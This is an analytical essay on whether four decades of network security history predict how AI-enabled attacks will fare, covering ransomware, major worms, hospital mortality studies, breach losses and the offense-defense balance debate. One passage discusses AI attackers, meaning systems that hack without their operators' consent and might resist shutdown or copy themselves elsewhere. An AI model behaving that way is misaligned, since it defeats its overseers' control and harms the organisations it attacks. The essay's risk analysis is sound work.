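# Cybersecurity as an analogy for AI risk: does the history of network security predict how AI attacks and defences will fare?

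## What does the comparison between hacking and AI risk claim?

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, networks and the data on them from people who want to steal, spy or do damage. Hackers have been breaking into networks since the 1980s, and for much of that time officials and security experts have warned of a digital catastrophe that has not come. Some writers now use this history as an analogy for the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). They expect attacks that use advanced AI, or that an AI system carries out by itself, to do plenty of harm that society absorbs, as it has with hacking. Others reply that the record proves little, or that catastrophe was avoided because of conditions that AI is removing.

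### An ordinary attack, step by step

The criminal group Ghost, also known as Cring, is a fair example of everyday computer crime. Its methods were not especially inventive, but it got into organisations in more than 70 countries. In February 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and a body that shares security information among American state and local governments published a joint advisory on the group. *CISA Releases Joint Advisory on Ghost (Cring) Ransomware* (2025), a notice from the Western Australian government's security centre (WA SOC), lists schools, health services, government networks, religious institutions and many small firms among the victims.

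Such an attack starts with a vulnerability, a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. Someone has to find the flaw first, and that may be the software's maker, an outside researcher or a criminal. CISA's *#StopRansomware* advisory lists the flaws that Ghost used, with their numbers in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. One of them, CVE-2018-13379, affects a device that many offices install so that staff can connect from home. A specially written web request makes the device send back private files, which can include passwords.

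An attacker who knows about a vulnerability still needs an exploit, a working method or program that uses the vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. Writing one can take skill, but according to CISA (2025), Ghost used publicly available code against organisations that ran outdated software on their internet-facing services.

When the exploit works, the attacker gains access to one machine. This is a breach, an incident in which an intruder gets into an organisation's systems or data. That machine may hold nothing of value. JD Supra's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory Released on Ghost (Cring) Ransomware* describes how the group then raised its own privileges, obtained passwords, evaded defences, moved to other machines and copied data out. The attack ended with ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data so that the attacker can demand payment. A spy or a data thief follows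 much the same steps but does not demand a ransom.

A patch would have kept Ghost out. A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability, and it protects only the machines it is installed on. Two of the vulnerabilities in the advisory have catalogue numbers from 2009 and 2010, so they had been public for more than ten years. CYNET CSIRT, the incident response team of Cyprus's academic network, notes that the group targeted networks where nobody had applied the available patches. Patching can't protect against a flaw that only the attacker knows about (a zero-day), because nobody has written a patch for it.

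Detection can help once the intruder is inside. Monitoring software or an alert administrator may detect a login at an odd hour, or an office printer's account reading the password store, and cut the machine off before the ransomware runs. How much time the defenders have depends partly on how they built the network. The advisory recommends segmentation, which means dividing a network into parts so that access to one does not give access to the others. Defence in depth means arranging several such layers, so that an attacker who gets past one still meets others.

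The last defence is a backup. An organisation with a clean copy of its data can wipe its machines and start again without paying a ransom, although the backup does nothing to keep the intruder out. The advisory specifies that copies must be kept separate from the main systems, where an intruder cannot alter or encrypt them. Even with a perfect backup, the gang can still threaten to publish the data it stole.

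The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko told Communications of the ACM in 2019 that experts had known these methods for decades, and that using them would have prevented most of the damaging attacks on record. He said organisations had not adopted them because cybersecurity "has simply not been very important". The reassuring view of AI attacks builds on that explanation.

### The argument in four steps

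The comparison depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Here the word means harm on a national or global scale that society cannot repair within a few years. The ruin of one firm does not qualify, and a country could lose its payment systems for two weeks, at enormous cost, without meeting this standard.

The standard also fits what the optimists have said. In his essay *Cybersecurity Is Not Very Important*, excerpted at length in Fabius Maximus' 2019 blog post *Why hackers haven't destroyed America*, Odlyzko writes that one or more "digital Pearl Harbors" will almost surely take place. He expects them to resemble the other disasters that societies live through, so one spectacular attack would not refute him. He asks whether any digital attack has hurt a large population as badly as Hurricane Maria hurt Puerto Rico in 2017.

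With that definition in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Computer networks have been insecure for decades, and attackers have attacked them widely throughout.
2. In all that time no catastrophe has followed, and breaches that ruin large organisations have been rare.
3. Attacks by or with advanced AI pose the same kind of problem.
4. So society will probably contain those attacks too.

Five writers come up repeatedly in the dispute over these steps. Three offer versions of the reassuring reading, and two give reasons to doubt it. Odlyzko argued in *Providing Security With Insecure Systems* (2010) that people cannot build secure systems and have coped by relying on the institutions and habits of the physical world. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technology, holds that the balance between attack and defence has stayed stable through several technological revolutions,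 so anyone who expects AI to upset it carries the burden of proof. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes in *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?* (2025) an uneasy balance that depends on three things, one of which he thinks AI is weakening. Among the doubters, the economist Robin Hanson predicts in *The Coming Hackastrophe*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that for perhaps a few years anyone will be able to hack most software cheaply. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, granted in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay* (2019), on his blog Schneier on Security, that Odlyzko was right about the past, but worried that computers able to act on the physical world would make security "a matter of life and death".

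Odlyzko's work supports steps 1 and 2. In 2010 he imagined a Martian who arrives on Earth, reads the news and concludes that computer security is in crisis. He wrote that the Martian would have concluded the same ten, twenty or thirty years earlier, because the alarms had hardly changed except in volume. But he was writing before today's AI systems existed. Later writers added step 3, which needs separate support.

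Some of that support comes from practitioners. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find vulnerabilities and turn them into exploits without expert guidance. Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre, said that such models were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities", as Manthorpe (2026) reported in *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats amid Anthropic's new Mythos model*. If he is right, the flaws are of a familiar type and the familiar remedies apply to them. In the same interview, Horne still called the models "warning shots" and pressed organisations to improve their defences far more urgently.

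Tom Johansmeyer makes a different case for step 3 in *AI and Cyber*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. He recalls that two Rand Corporation analysts announced in 1993 that cyberwar was coming, and that this idea dominated for nearly twenty years before the scholar Thomas Rid argued that no cyberwar had ever happened or was likely to. Johansmeyer thinks fear of AI attacks is following the same path and overlooks what AI can do for defenders. His argument mostly compares two waves of alarm. It gives a reason to discount expert warnings somewhat, since experts have exaggerated before, but it does much less to show that the attacks themselves, which are the subject of step 3, are alike.

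### Three conclusions that people run together

"Society will contain them" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

The comparison can mean that people, gangs and states that use AI to carry out attacks will not cause a catastrophe. Testing this claim requires evidence about the worst cases, including whether an attacker with AI could disable electricity, payments or hospitals in many places at once, how long repairs would take, and how many groups would have both the means and the wish to try. The number of ordinary incidents is weak evidence either way, because ransom payments could rise tenfold and harm thousands of organisations without causing a catastrophe.

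Tabarrok's thesis instead concerns the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. To show that AI leaves this balance roughly unchanged, researchers would have to measure costs on both sides, against similar targets, before and after the new tools arrive. These include the attacker's time and money to find a flaw and build an exploit, and the defender's cost of finding the same flaw, writing a patch and installing it on every machine that needs it. A steady number of breaches would not show that the balance is unchanged, because defenders may have kept the number steady by spending far more.

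The balance between attackers and defenders can shift without a catastrophe. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan think there may be "a few years of constant hacks" before defenders come out ahead. That would be a large but temporary change in the balance, well short of a catastrophe. A catastrophe could also happen without any such change. In *The Digital Security Equilibrium*, the Blavatnik School of Government's version of his essay, Martin mentions a US assessment that China can already launch devastating attacks on American infrastructure but is unlikely to do so outside a serious confrontation, most likely over Taiwan.

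The boldest version of the comparison is that society can handle AI attackers as it handles hackers. An AI attacker is an AI system that itself breaks into or damages systems without its operators wanting it to. In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, Schneier drew a related distinction between AI systems that people use for hacking and AI systems that become hackers themselves. Police can arrest human hackers, governments can threaten the states that shelter them, and banks can block their money, which is part of what restrains them. Showing that society can handle AI attackers too would require evidence that operators can notice such a system, shut it down and keep it from copying itself elsewhere, even when it already works inside the organisation with legitimate access. A year of successful defence against ransomware gangs would not provide that evidence,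 and Odlyzko's and Tabarrok's historical cases provide little, since people were behind all the attacks in them.

### What a strong analogy needs

The comparison is a simple argument from analogy. The argument is that hacking with or by advanced AI (the target) is like the past four decades of hacking by people (the source) in certain known ways, and since hacking by people has not led to catastrophe, AI hacking probably won't either.

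Such an argument can't be judged by counting resemblances, because a resemblance may have no bearing on the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example. Having the same colour is a relation among swans that obeys the same logical rules as congruence among line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody would infer that congruent line segments do too, because those shared rules have no connection with why swans flock.

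Philosophers have tried to define that connection. Mary Hesse required the shared features to be causally related, in the source (here, network security), to the feature being predicted. More recently, Paul Bartha required a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the predicted one, and no critical difference in the target (AI) that would break it.

Hesse's version may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning resembled laboratory electricity in a dozen other respects, though he knew of no causal link between those respects and attraction to points. A long enough regularity can provide some evidence by itself, and Tabarrok's case relies on one. But Franklin proposed an experiment to test his prediction, and nobody can test a world of cheap AI hacking on a small scale first.

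Some resemblances even count against the conclusion. The encyclopedia discusses an argument that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Both places are cold, but cold makes life harder, so this similarity doesn't help the argument. Step 1 has the same defect. Networks were full of security holes in the past and still will be when AI systems attack them, but society avoided catastrophe despite those holes.

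So the argument depends on what has prevented catastrophe. If it was mainly patches and backups, Horne's remark is reassuring, because those remedies also apply to the familiar flaws that AI tools expose. Hanson thinks the holes stayed mostly harmless because finding and using them took people a lot of work. *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI* gives a similar account, in which poor security was tolerable while hacking was expensive and richer or easier targets were available. On either account, it hardly matters that the flaws are the same, because cheap AI labour removes what protected people. Odlyzko gives some of the credit to criminals' mistakes and their need for accomplices, which would restrain a gang with AI tools less and might not restrain an AI attacker at all. One of Martin's three supports, that people have mostly not entrusted their physical safety to computers alone, looks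 more likely to hold. A pilot who can land by hand when the systems fail can do so whether a person or an AI system caused the failure.

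## How much damage have hackers done so far?

Seven attacks between 1988 and 2025 show fairly well how bad the worst hacking has been. The early ones mostly clogged networks, while the more recent ones stopped companies from working, which costs each victim far more and takes longer to fix.

### From the Morris worm to Jaguar Land Rover

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a computer science student at Cornell, released a worm, malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. It deleted nothing, but it infected the same machines over and over until they slowed to a halt, and university administrators needed a day or two to work out and share fixes. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, by the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, repeats the usual figure that the worm infected 10% of the internet in under 24 hours. That figure has a weak basis. The programmer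 Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, later recalled that someone had guessed there were 60,000 computers online and that the worm might have reached a tenth of them. The US General Accounting Office put the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million.

In January 2003, the SQL Slammer worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. The number of infected systems doubled every 8.5 seconds, and in under ten minutes the worm had reached almost every machine it could infect. The harm came from the flood of traffic it sent out, as it carried no destructive code. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, recalls that the investment bank where he worked cut itself off from the internet for a week while staff patched its machines, and that the episode cost it millions of dollars. Slammer was one of about ten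 big worms between 1999 and 2004, which together cost more than $250 billion in 2025 dollars, according to an estimate by RUSI commentator Tom Johansmeyer that Healey cites. If the estimate is right, the worst period for this kind of attack ended more than twenty years ago.

WannaCry, a worm that carried ransomware, spread in May 2017. It used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and then lost control of. Microsoft had issued a patch two months earlier. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, stopped the encryption on the first day by triggering the worm's kill switch. He writes that WannaCry spread to between 3 and 16 million systems but encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand. In England, the National Health Service (NHS) cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and most of its hospitals were back to normal within about a week.

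NotPetya followed six weeks later. Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread through the networks of multinationals with offices in Ukraine. It looked like ransomware, but paying did not bring the data back. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days and put its loss at up to $300 million, about 1% of a year's revenue. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion. In an essay for the Blavatnik School of Government, Ciaran Martin puts the combined damage from WannaCry and NotPetya slightly above that.

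The attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 was technically minor. A criminal gang used a stolen password to log in to a disused remote-access account, and encrypted some of the company's office systems. Colonial then shut down the pipeline itself as a precaution. The pipeline carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, so drivers queued and thousands of filling stations ran dry. Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million and restarted the pipeline after five days. The US government later recovered about half of the ransom.

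Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, passes insurance claims between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. In February 2024 intruders used stolen credentials to log in to a portal that lacked multi-factor authentication. UnitedHealth disconnected the systems and paid a $22 million ransom. Many clinics and pharmacies went weeks without normal payments, and the main claims service was not fully restored until November. The intruders took data on about 190 million people. UnitedHealth estimated that the attack cost it about $3.1 billion in 2024, or 0.8% of its revenue.

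Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) stopped making cars for about five weeks after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades such events, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected about 5,000 organisations, many of them small suppliers. Official statisticians calculated that the fall in car production took 0.17 percentage points off British output in September, a rare case of a breach at one company showing up in the national accounts.

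### The disasters that officials predicted

People have predicted a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" or its equivalent since the early 1990s. Martin recalls a 2010 Economist cover showing a Manhattan-like skyline under a 9/11-style attack, and warnings from Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary. In an October 2012 speech, Panetta described a scenario in which attackers derail trains, poison water supplies and shut down electricity across large parts of the country, causing physical destruction and loss of life.

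Some of what forecasters feared has happened, but on a much smaller scale. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours. Colonial Pipeline's customers lost fuel for about a week because the company chose to shut down its pipeline after a ransomware attack. NotPetya spread across the world in a day, as the gloomier forecasters had expected of a cyberweapon, but it mostly damaged office computers.

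Andrew Odlyzko uses Hurricane Maria as a benchmark. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that the storm led to 2,975 deaths in Puerto Rico, and the US government put the damage at $90 billion, close to a year of the island's output. NotPetya caused $10 billion in damage, spread across a world economy of about $80 trillion. Nothing on the list came close to causing harm that a society could not repair within a few years. This record does not settle how much damage to expect over the next few decades, because losses from hacking are very uneven and the largest possible event may not have happened yet.

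### How many people have died?

Martin notes that official statistics in most developed countries attribute no deaths to cyberattacks. This reflects how doctors fill in death certificates as much as it reflects the harm done by hacking. If a patient dies because a blood test came back late, the doctor will record the illness the patient already had as the cause of death.

In a working paper, *Hacked to Pieces?*, the University of Minnesota health economists McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay identified 74 ransomware attacks that hit 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021, and linked them to hospitals' bills to Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. They compared patients who were in hospital on the day staff discovered the attack with patients whose stays had begun and ended in the previous five weeks. People in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have already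 gone home, so that comparison alone would exaggerate the harm. The economists therefore made the same comparison at unattacked hospitals elsewhere in the same state, and counted only how much larger the gap was at the attacked ones.

The appendix to *Hacked to Pieces?* by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay shows that the death rate among patients who were in hospital when an attack began rose by 1.27 to 1.40 percentage points, from a base of about 3.7%. That is roughly one extra death for every 75 of these patients. The range comes from using two control groups. A journal published the final version of the paper in 2026.

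The often-quoted total of 42 to 67 deaths comes from an earlier working version of the analysis, according to Paubox's *Study ties hospital ransomware to 38% mortality increase*. In that version, the estimated increase in mortality was only 0.77 to 1.2 percentage points, so repeating the calculation with the published estimates would probably give a somewhat higher total.

Even this figure might be too low. The data cover only patients in traditional Medicare, which leaves out everyone with private insurance and nearly everyone under 65. The main estimate also leaves out people who arrived after the attack began. McGlave and colleagues found a smaller increase of about half a percentage point among those patients, but they trust that result less because hospitals under attack turn ambulances away and so treat a different mix of people.

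Other results point the opposite way. When Neprash and colleagues leave out the two largest attacks, the estimated effect shrinks slightly and becomes much less certain. They find no clear increase in deaths at neighbouring hospitals, although those took in most of the diverted patients. The working paper also finds no matching rise in deaths within 30 days, including deaths after leaving hospital. Perhaps some of the patients who died during an attack would have died within weeks anyway, at home or in a hospice.

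The evidence from Britain is more limited. A ransomware attack in June 2024 on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, led to more than 10,000 cancelled appointments. The Independent reported that an investigation had found that a long wait for a blood test contributed to one patient's death, and that health officials had confirmed harm to 170 patients. Pharmacy Business' *UK health officials say patient's death partially down to cyberattack* (2025) called this one of the first confirmed deaths linked to hacking.

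Studies conflict on whether WannaCry increased hospital deaths. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, found about 6% fewer admissions a day at infected hospitals and no rise in deaths in emergency departments. A later study of NHS data systems, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, reports that hospitals affected by WannaCry had a clearly higher mortality index in 2017. But that index covers the whole year, and a disruption of about a week could hardly have changed it much. It seems more likely that hospitals with neglected computers also had other problems that raised the index.

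In the United States, CISA used an indirect method to look for deaths from ransomware. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ransomware attacks and patient mortality*, CISA's analysts found that excess deaths tended to follow two to six weeks after intensive care wards filled past a certain point. They then looked for the same strain in Vermont during an attack in October 2020. Covid was filling the same wards at the time, so the method reveals little about the effect of the attack alone.

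If the Minnesota total were too low by a factor of ten, ransomware would have killed roughly 400 to 700 people in American hospitals over six years. That would be a serious crime wave, but a single hurricane has killed many more people on one island.

### What a breach costs a large company

Optimists also claim that breaches rarely ruin large organisations. The older evidence is a 2016 paper by Sasha Romanosky of the RAND Corporation, who studied about 12,000 incidents. The typical incident cost the victim less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of annual revenue. Retailers lost roughly three times that share to theft and stock errors.

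The median loss from a cyber incident rose from 0.08% of the victim's annual revenue in 2008 to 0.65% in 2024, according to the *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) by the Cyentia Institute, a research firm that studies cyber losses. One incident in twenty costs the victim more than 117% of a year's revenue. The institute's database covers more than 150,000 incidents and is drawn from lawsuits, company filings and breach notices.

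The breakdown by size shows which companies those are. The last column divides each loss by the smallest revenue in its band, so the true share of revenue is lower for most companies.

| Annual revenue of the victim | Median loss | Loss exceeded in 1 case in 20 | The same loss as a share of revenue, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $10 billion | $2.2 million | $266 million | 2.7% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $1.8 million | $61.8 million | 6.2% |
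| $100 million to $1 billion | $467,000 | $12.3 million | 12.3% |
| Under $100 million | $357,000 | $9.1 million | no limit |

So the losses that exceed a year's revenue must fall mostly on small firms. A $9 million loss would bankrupt a company with $5 million in annual revenue but would barely affect one the size of UnitedHealth.

The damage looks milder in insurance claims. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) examined about 70,000 American claims from 2019 to 2025 and found a median loss of $83,000. Losses in the worst 2.5% of cases started at no more than 2% of revenue for companies with more than $25 million in revenue, and at over 7% for smaller companies.

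That is far below Cyentia's 117%, mainly because of how incidents get into each dataset. Cyentia's figures cover incidents that leave a public record and whose losses can be estimated, which favours expensive ones. Verizon's claims include many small events, but insurers pay only for what the policy covers, up to a limit. The worst claims over attacks and faults in widely used software exceeded $100 million, and Verizon notes that those sums are the policy limits, not the victims' full losses. The true distribution for small firms probably lies between the two datasets, which roughly agree for large firms.

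Other insurers' figures are consistent with that. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the average claim Chubb received from American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue doubled in 2025, to about $4.4 million. That is less than 0.5% of revenue even for the smallest of these companies. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), 24% of claims from large companies reached $5 million, but those companies had average revenue of $12.5 billion.

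However, the International Monetary Fund calculated in its April 2024 Global Financial Stability Report that the size of extreme losses had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. A company with $3 billion in revenue might not be able to absorb a loss that large, though one with $100 billion can. The closest example is the credit bureau Equifax, whose 2017 breach exposed the records of about 147 million Americans. The breach cost Equifax at least $1.4 billion over the next two years, more than 40% of one year's revenue, but the company is still in business. JLR itself bore more than half of the £1.9 billion loss, or 3 to 4% of its annual revenue, and the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to help it through.

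On this evidence, the optimists are right about large companies, though the costs are growing. Cyentia Institute estimates that a typical firm's chance of a significant incident in any year has risen from 2.5% to 9.3% since 2008, although part of the rise reflects laws that force companies to disclose breaches. For companies with more than $100 billion in revenue, the chance has fallen by a third according to one passage of the study and by half according to another.

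### Organisations that did not survive

Some organisations have closed after an attack. DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued the digital certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. In 2011 an intruder created hundreds of fake certificates, including one for Google that someone used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt within a month. Its parent company had bought it earlier that year for about $13 million.

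Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange with only a few dozen staff, handled most of the world's bitcoin trading at its height. It collapsed in February 2014 and reported about 850,000 bitcoins missing, worth nearly half a billion dollars at the time, though it later found 200,000 of them. Thieves had been stealing from it since 2011 without anyone there noticing, so much of the blame lies with bad bookkeeping.

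KNP Logistics, a British haulage group with about 500 lorries, is the clearest case of ransomware putting a company out of business. Criminals got into its systems in 2023, apparently by guessing an employee's password, and encrypted its records. The administrators said that the group could not raise the money it needed without its financial data, and about 700 people lost their jobs. The haulage market was already difficult, and a richer company might have survived.

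Other companies of similar size or smaller have also failed after attacks. The parent of the American Medical Collection Agency, a debt collector with just over 100 employees, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 after a breach exposed about 20 million patients' details. The Finnish psychotherapy chain Vastaamo went bankrupt in 2021 after a blackmailer published patients' therapy notes. Travelex, a larger currency exchange firm, cut 1,300 British jobs in 2020 after a ransomware attack, but it also had heavy debts, and the pandemic had stopped people from travelling. Its lenders kept the business going.

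The list is certainly incomplete, since a shop or dental practice that closes after an attack may never make the news. For years security vendors claimed that 60% of small businesses fail within six months of an attack. They usually credited this to the US National Cyber Security Alliance, which has said that the figure did not come from its research. Nobody has a reliable count for small firms. Closures of large firms are easier to check because they make headlines, and none of the large victims described above has closed.

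### Adding it all up

Published figures for the annual cost of cybercrime differ by a factor of several hundred. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI for 2024. The research firm Cybersecurity Ventures predicted a worldwide cost of $10.5 trillion for 2025, more than the combined GDP of Germany and Japan.

The two estimates differ partly because they count different things. The FBI counts losses that victims, mostly American, choose to report. Cybersecurity Ventures includes lost productivity, stolen intellectual property and damage to reputation, which nobody can observe directly. Its 2025 figure of $10.5 trillion is also an extrapolation from $6 trillion in 2021, assuming growth of 15% a year.

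The choice of average matters nearly as much. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives a mean cost of $4.99 million per breach, which includes lost business. Verizon's median is $83,000. The mean of Verizon's data would also be seven figures, but its researchers decline to publish it because a few enormous claims raise it far above what most victims lose. The mean is still the right figure for calculating total losses.

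A rough estimate of the annual cost of cyber incidents, based on Cyentia Institute's figures, depends heavily on whether it uses the median or the mean loss. About 12,000 significant incidents a year now enter the public record. At the past decade's median loss of $603,000, they would cost about $7 billion a year, and at the mean of $14 million they would cost $168 billion. The mean is the right average for calculating a total, but this one may be too high because it comes only from incidents whose cost became public, which are probably the expensive ones. The total could also be too low, because many incidents never become public and the recorded losses leave out most indirect harm.

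Surveys are even less reliable, because a single answer can distort the total, as Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research showed in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). If one respondent in 1,000 mistakenly or dishonestly reports a $50,000 loss, that answer alone adds $50 to the average loss per person, and so $10 billion to the estimate for a population of 200 million.

Estimates of the damage differ widely even for a single well-studied attack. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Xtreme Edition* covers about 100 of the largest incidents of 2015 to 2019, with $18 billion in total recorded losses. NotPetya accounts for nearly 20% of these losses, or about $3.6 billion. The White House figure for NotPetya is almost three times as high because it also includes an estimate of losses that no company reported.

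The trillion-dollar totals are hard to believe. A cost of $10.5 trillion a year would be about 9% of world output. A loss that large would be obvious in economic statistics, since five idle weeks at one carmaker were enough to show up in Britain's monthly figures. The $168 billion figure is about 0.15% of world output. Johansmeyer's estimate for the worm years is about $42 billion a year, or about 0.07% of world output at the time. Either estimate could be several times too low and the annual cost of hacking would still be below 1% of the world economy.

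## What can a record without a catastrophe prove?

Hacking has not yet caused a catastrophe, so step 2 of the reassuring argument holds. How well that record predicts the next few decades depends on why losses have stayed small and how much we can learn about rare disasters from a period without one.

### Tabarrok's case for stability

*The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) makes the fullest case for trusting the record. Since the 1970s, computing has become about ten million times cheaper, and encryption, the internet, online shopping and smartphones have arrived. Yet cyberattacks have neither died out nor taken over the world, and no major country has gained a decisive advantage. Tabarrok asks what people in the 1970s would have predicted if they had known that terrorists would one day carry more computing power in their pockets than IBM had ever produced. They would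 probably have expected a large shift in the balance between attackers and defenders.

He sees the same stability elsewhere. Deaths in war per head of population varied a lot between 1400 and 2013 but show almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold with no noticeable effect on biological attacks. Because of these cases, he puts the burden of proof on those who expect AI to be different. He accepts that AI may differ from every earlier technology, or that some threshold lies ahead, but he wants a lot of evidence for such a claim.

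The war figures are the weaker part of this. Ben Stewart pointed out under Tabarrok's post that castles favoured defenders until cannons made them useless, and that machine guns and barbed wire favoured defenders again in the First World War. Cullen O'Keefe adds in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that a strong defence can even raise the death toll, because wars then last longer. War deaths can therefore stay flat while the balance between attack and defence changes a lot. The flat trend does support a narrower claim, which Stewart accepts, that such changes are not the main influence on how often countries fight or how many people die.

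Tabarrok also tentatively suggests that the stability arises because attackers have things to defend too. An invading army must hold the ground it takes, and hackers must keep their own systems secure, so a tool that makes breaking in easier also puts its users at risk. Another commenter, Wei Dai, replied that a person who wants to destroy the world has nothing to defend. Tabarrok's explanation fits most criminals, since even a ransomware gang has servers and money to protect, but it fits saboteurs poorly, and they are more likely than thieves to cause a catastrophe on purpose.

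### People put online what they can defend

Tabarrok judges the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity largely by losses, noting that viruses and ransomware have never endangered a large share of the online economy. But these losses are subject to a selection effect, because we observe them only in business that people chose to put online. A bank offers online accounts if it expects to lose less to fraud than it saves on branches; otherwise there are no accounts and no fraud to record. Losses will therefore look tolerable as a share of online business whichever side has the advantage.

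A record without a catastrophe can hide a large change, as encryption shows. In the Second World War the Allies put brilliant teams to work on breaking Germany's Enigma cipher machine, and for long periods nobody knew whether they would succeed. Today anyone can download free encryption software that, as far as is publicly known, no government can break directly, although a spy can still steal the key or hack the phone. Public-key encryption, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman made public in 1976, lets two strangers agree on a secret over a line that other people are listening to. Most experts had assumed this was impossible. Without it, an online shop could not safely take a card number from a new customer.

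Without public-key encryption, far less business would have moved online, but an observer could still have written that hacking endangers only a small share of the online economy. Encryption therefore shifted the balance greatly in favour of defenders, and Tabarrok's measure does not reflect that shift.

An optimist can answer that the same caution prevents catastrophes. If people keep valuable things offline when they can't protect them, losses will stay tolerable however AI changes the balance between attack and defence. This is a good answer for services that haven't launched yet. But hospitals, payment companies and electricity grids have already connected their systems, on the assumption that attacks would stay about as hard as they were, and they would need years to disconnect them. If attacks became much easier within months, these organisations would face them with their systems still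 connected.

### Spending, swings and survivors

Losses can also stay level because defenders keep paying more. Tabarrok writes that the US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, or nearly fivefold overall. He thinks this matches economic growth plus the growing share of the economy that is online. But this is only one budget, and private companies pay to defend their own networks. A proper test would compare all spending on protection with the value of what it protects, and neither Tabarrok nor his critics give these figures.

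His best answer, in a follow-up post called *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, is that if $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any defence that worked and cost less than the carriers it would otherwise lose. He compares people who fear the balance will collapse with those who predicted disaster when oil ran short. Those oil forecasts projected rising prices but left out the substitutes that high prices would encourage.

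This is a fair objection to anyone who projects better attacks and assumes that defenders will stand still. It also weakens the original thesis, because it allows the balance to shift a great deal as long as defenders can afford to respond. The argument now depends on countermeasures arriving in time and staying cheap relative to new attacks. One commenter on the follow-up objected that Tabarrok had assumed the second condition when he needed to show it.

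Timing matters because a stable average can include some very bad years. Tabarrok's graph of war deaths uses a logarithmic scale, on which a hundredfold rise looks modest. O'Keefe points out that a society conquered while attackers briefly have the advantage gains nothing when the balance later recovers. He also reads the graph as showing that the worst wars have become deadlier since 1600, relative to world population. Someone replied that seventeenth-century wars were just as deadly for the countries that fought them, and that the world wars stand out because so many countries fought at once. That is hardly comforting for computer networks, since a flaw in widely used software can expose organisations all over the world on the same day.

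The history of hacking gives Tabarrok some support. The wave of big worms around 2000 was a swing in attackers' favour, but it was short and the damage was bearable. This is only one case, and it doesn't show how bad a swing caused by AI would be.

Survivorship bias is another possible problem. People can only look back on a history they survived, so they will always find that humanity has not died out, whether the risk was high or low. This bias matters when estimating the risk of human extinction, but it barely affects the record of hacking, because even if an attack left a country without reliable electricity for several years, many people would survive to record it.

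The pseudonymous writer gwern made a better version of the point in reply to Tabarrok. Graphs of past war deaths cannot include deaths from weapons that were feasible but nobody built, such as the physicist Edward Teller's "backyard bomb", an enormous nuclear device. Perhaps ten governments at most have ever been able to consider such weapons, so their absence reflects a few decisions over a few decades. The same may be true of the most destructive cyberattacks. If only a few states can carry them out, the lack of a catastrophe so far mostly shows that those states have held back during a period when they have not fought one another directly.

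### What nobody noticed

Another commenter doubted that outsiders can judge the balance, because so little about governments' hacking operations is public. Criminal breaches are also hard to count. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, mention surveys in which 60% to 89% of security incidents went unreported, though they warn that these were informal polls of security staff. Even very large thefts can stay hidden for years. Hackers stole data on all 3 billion Yahoo accounts in 2013, and the company did not disclose the full number until 2017.

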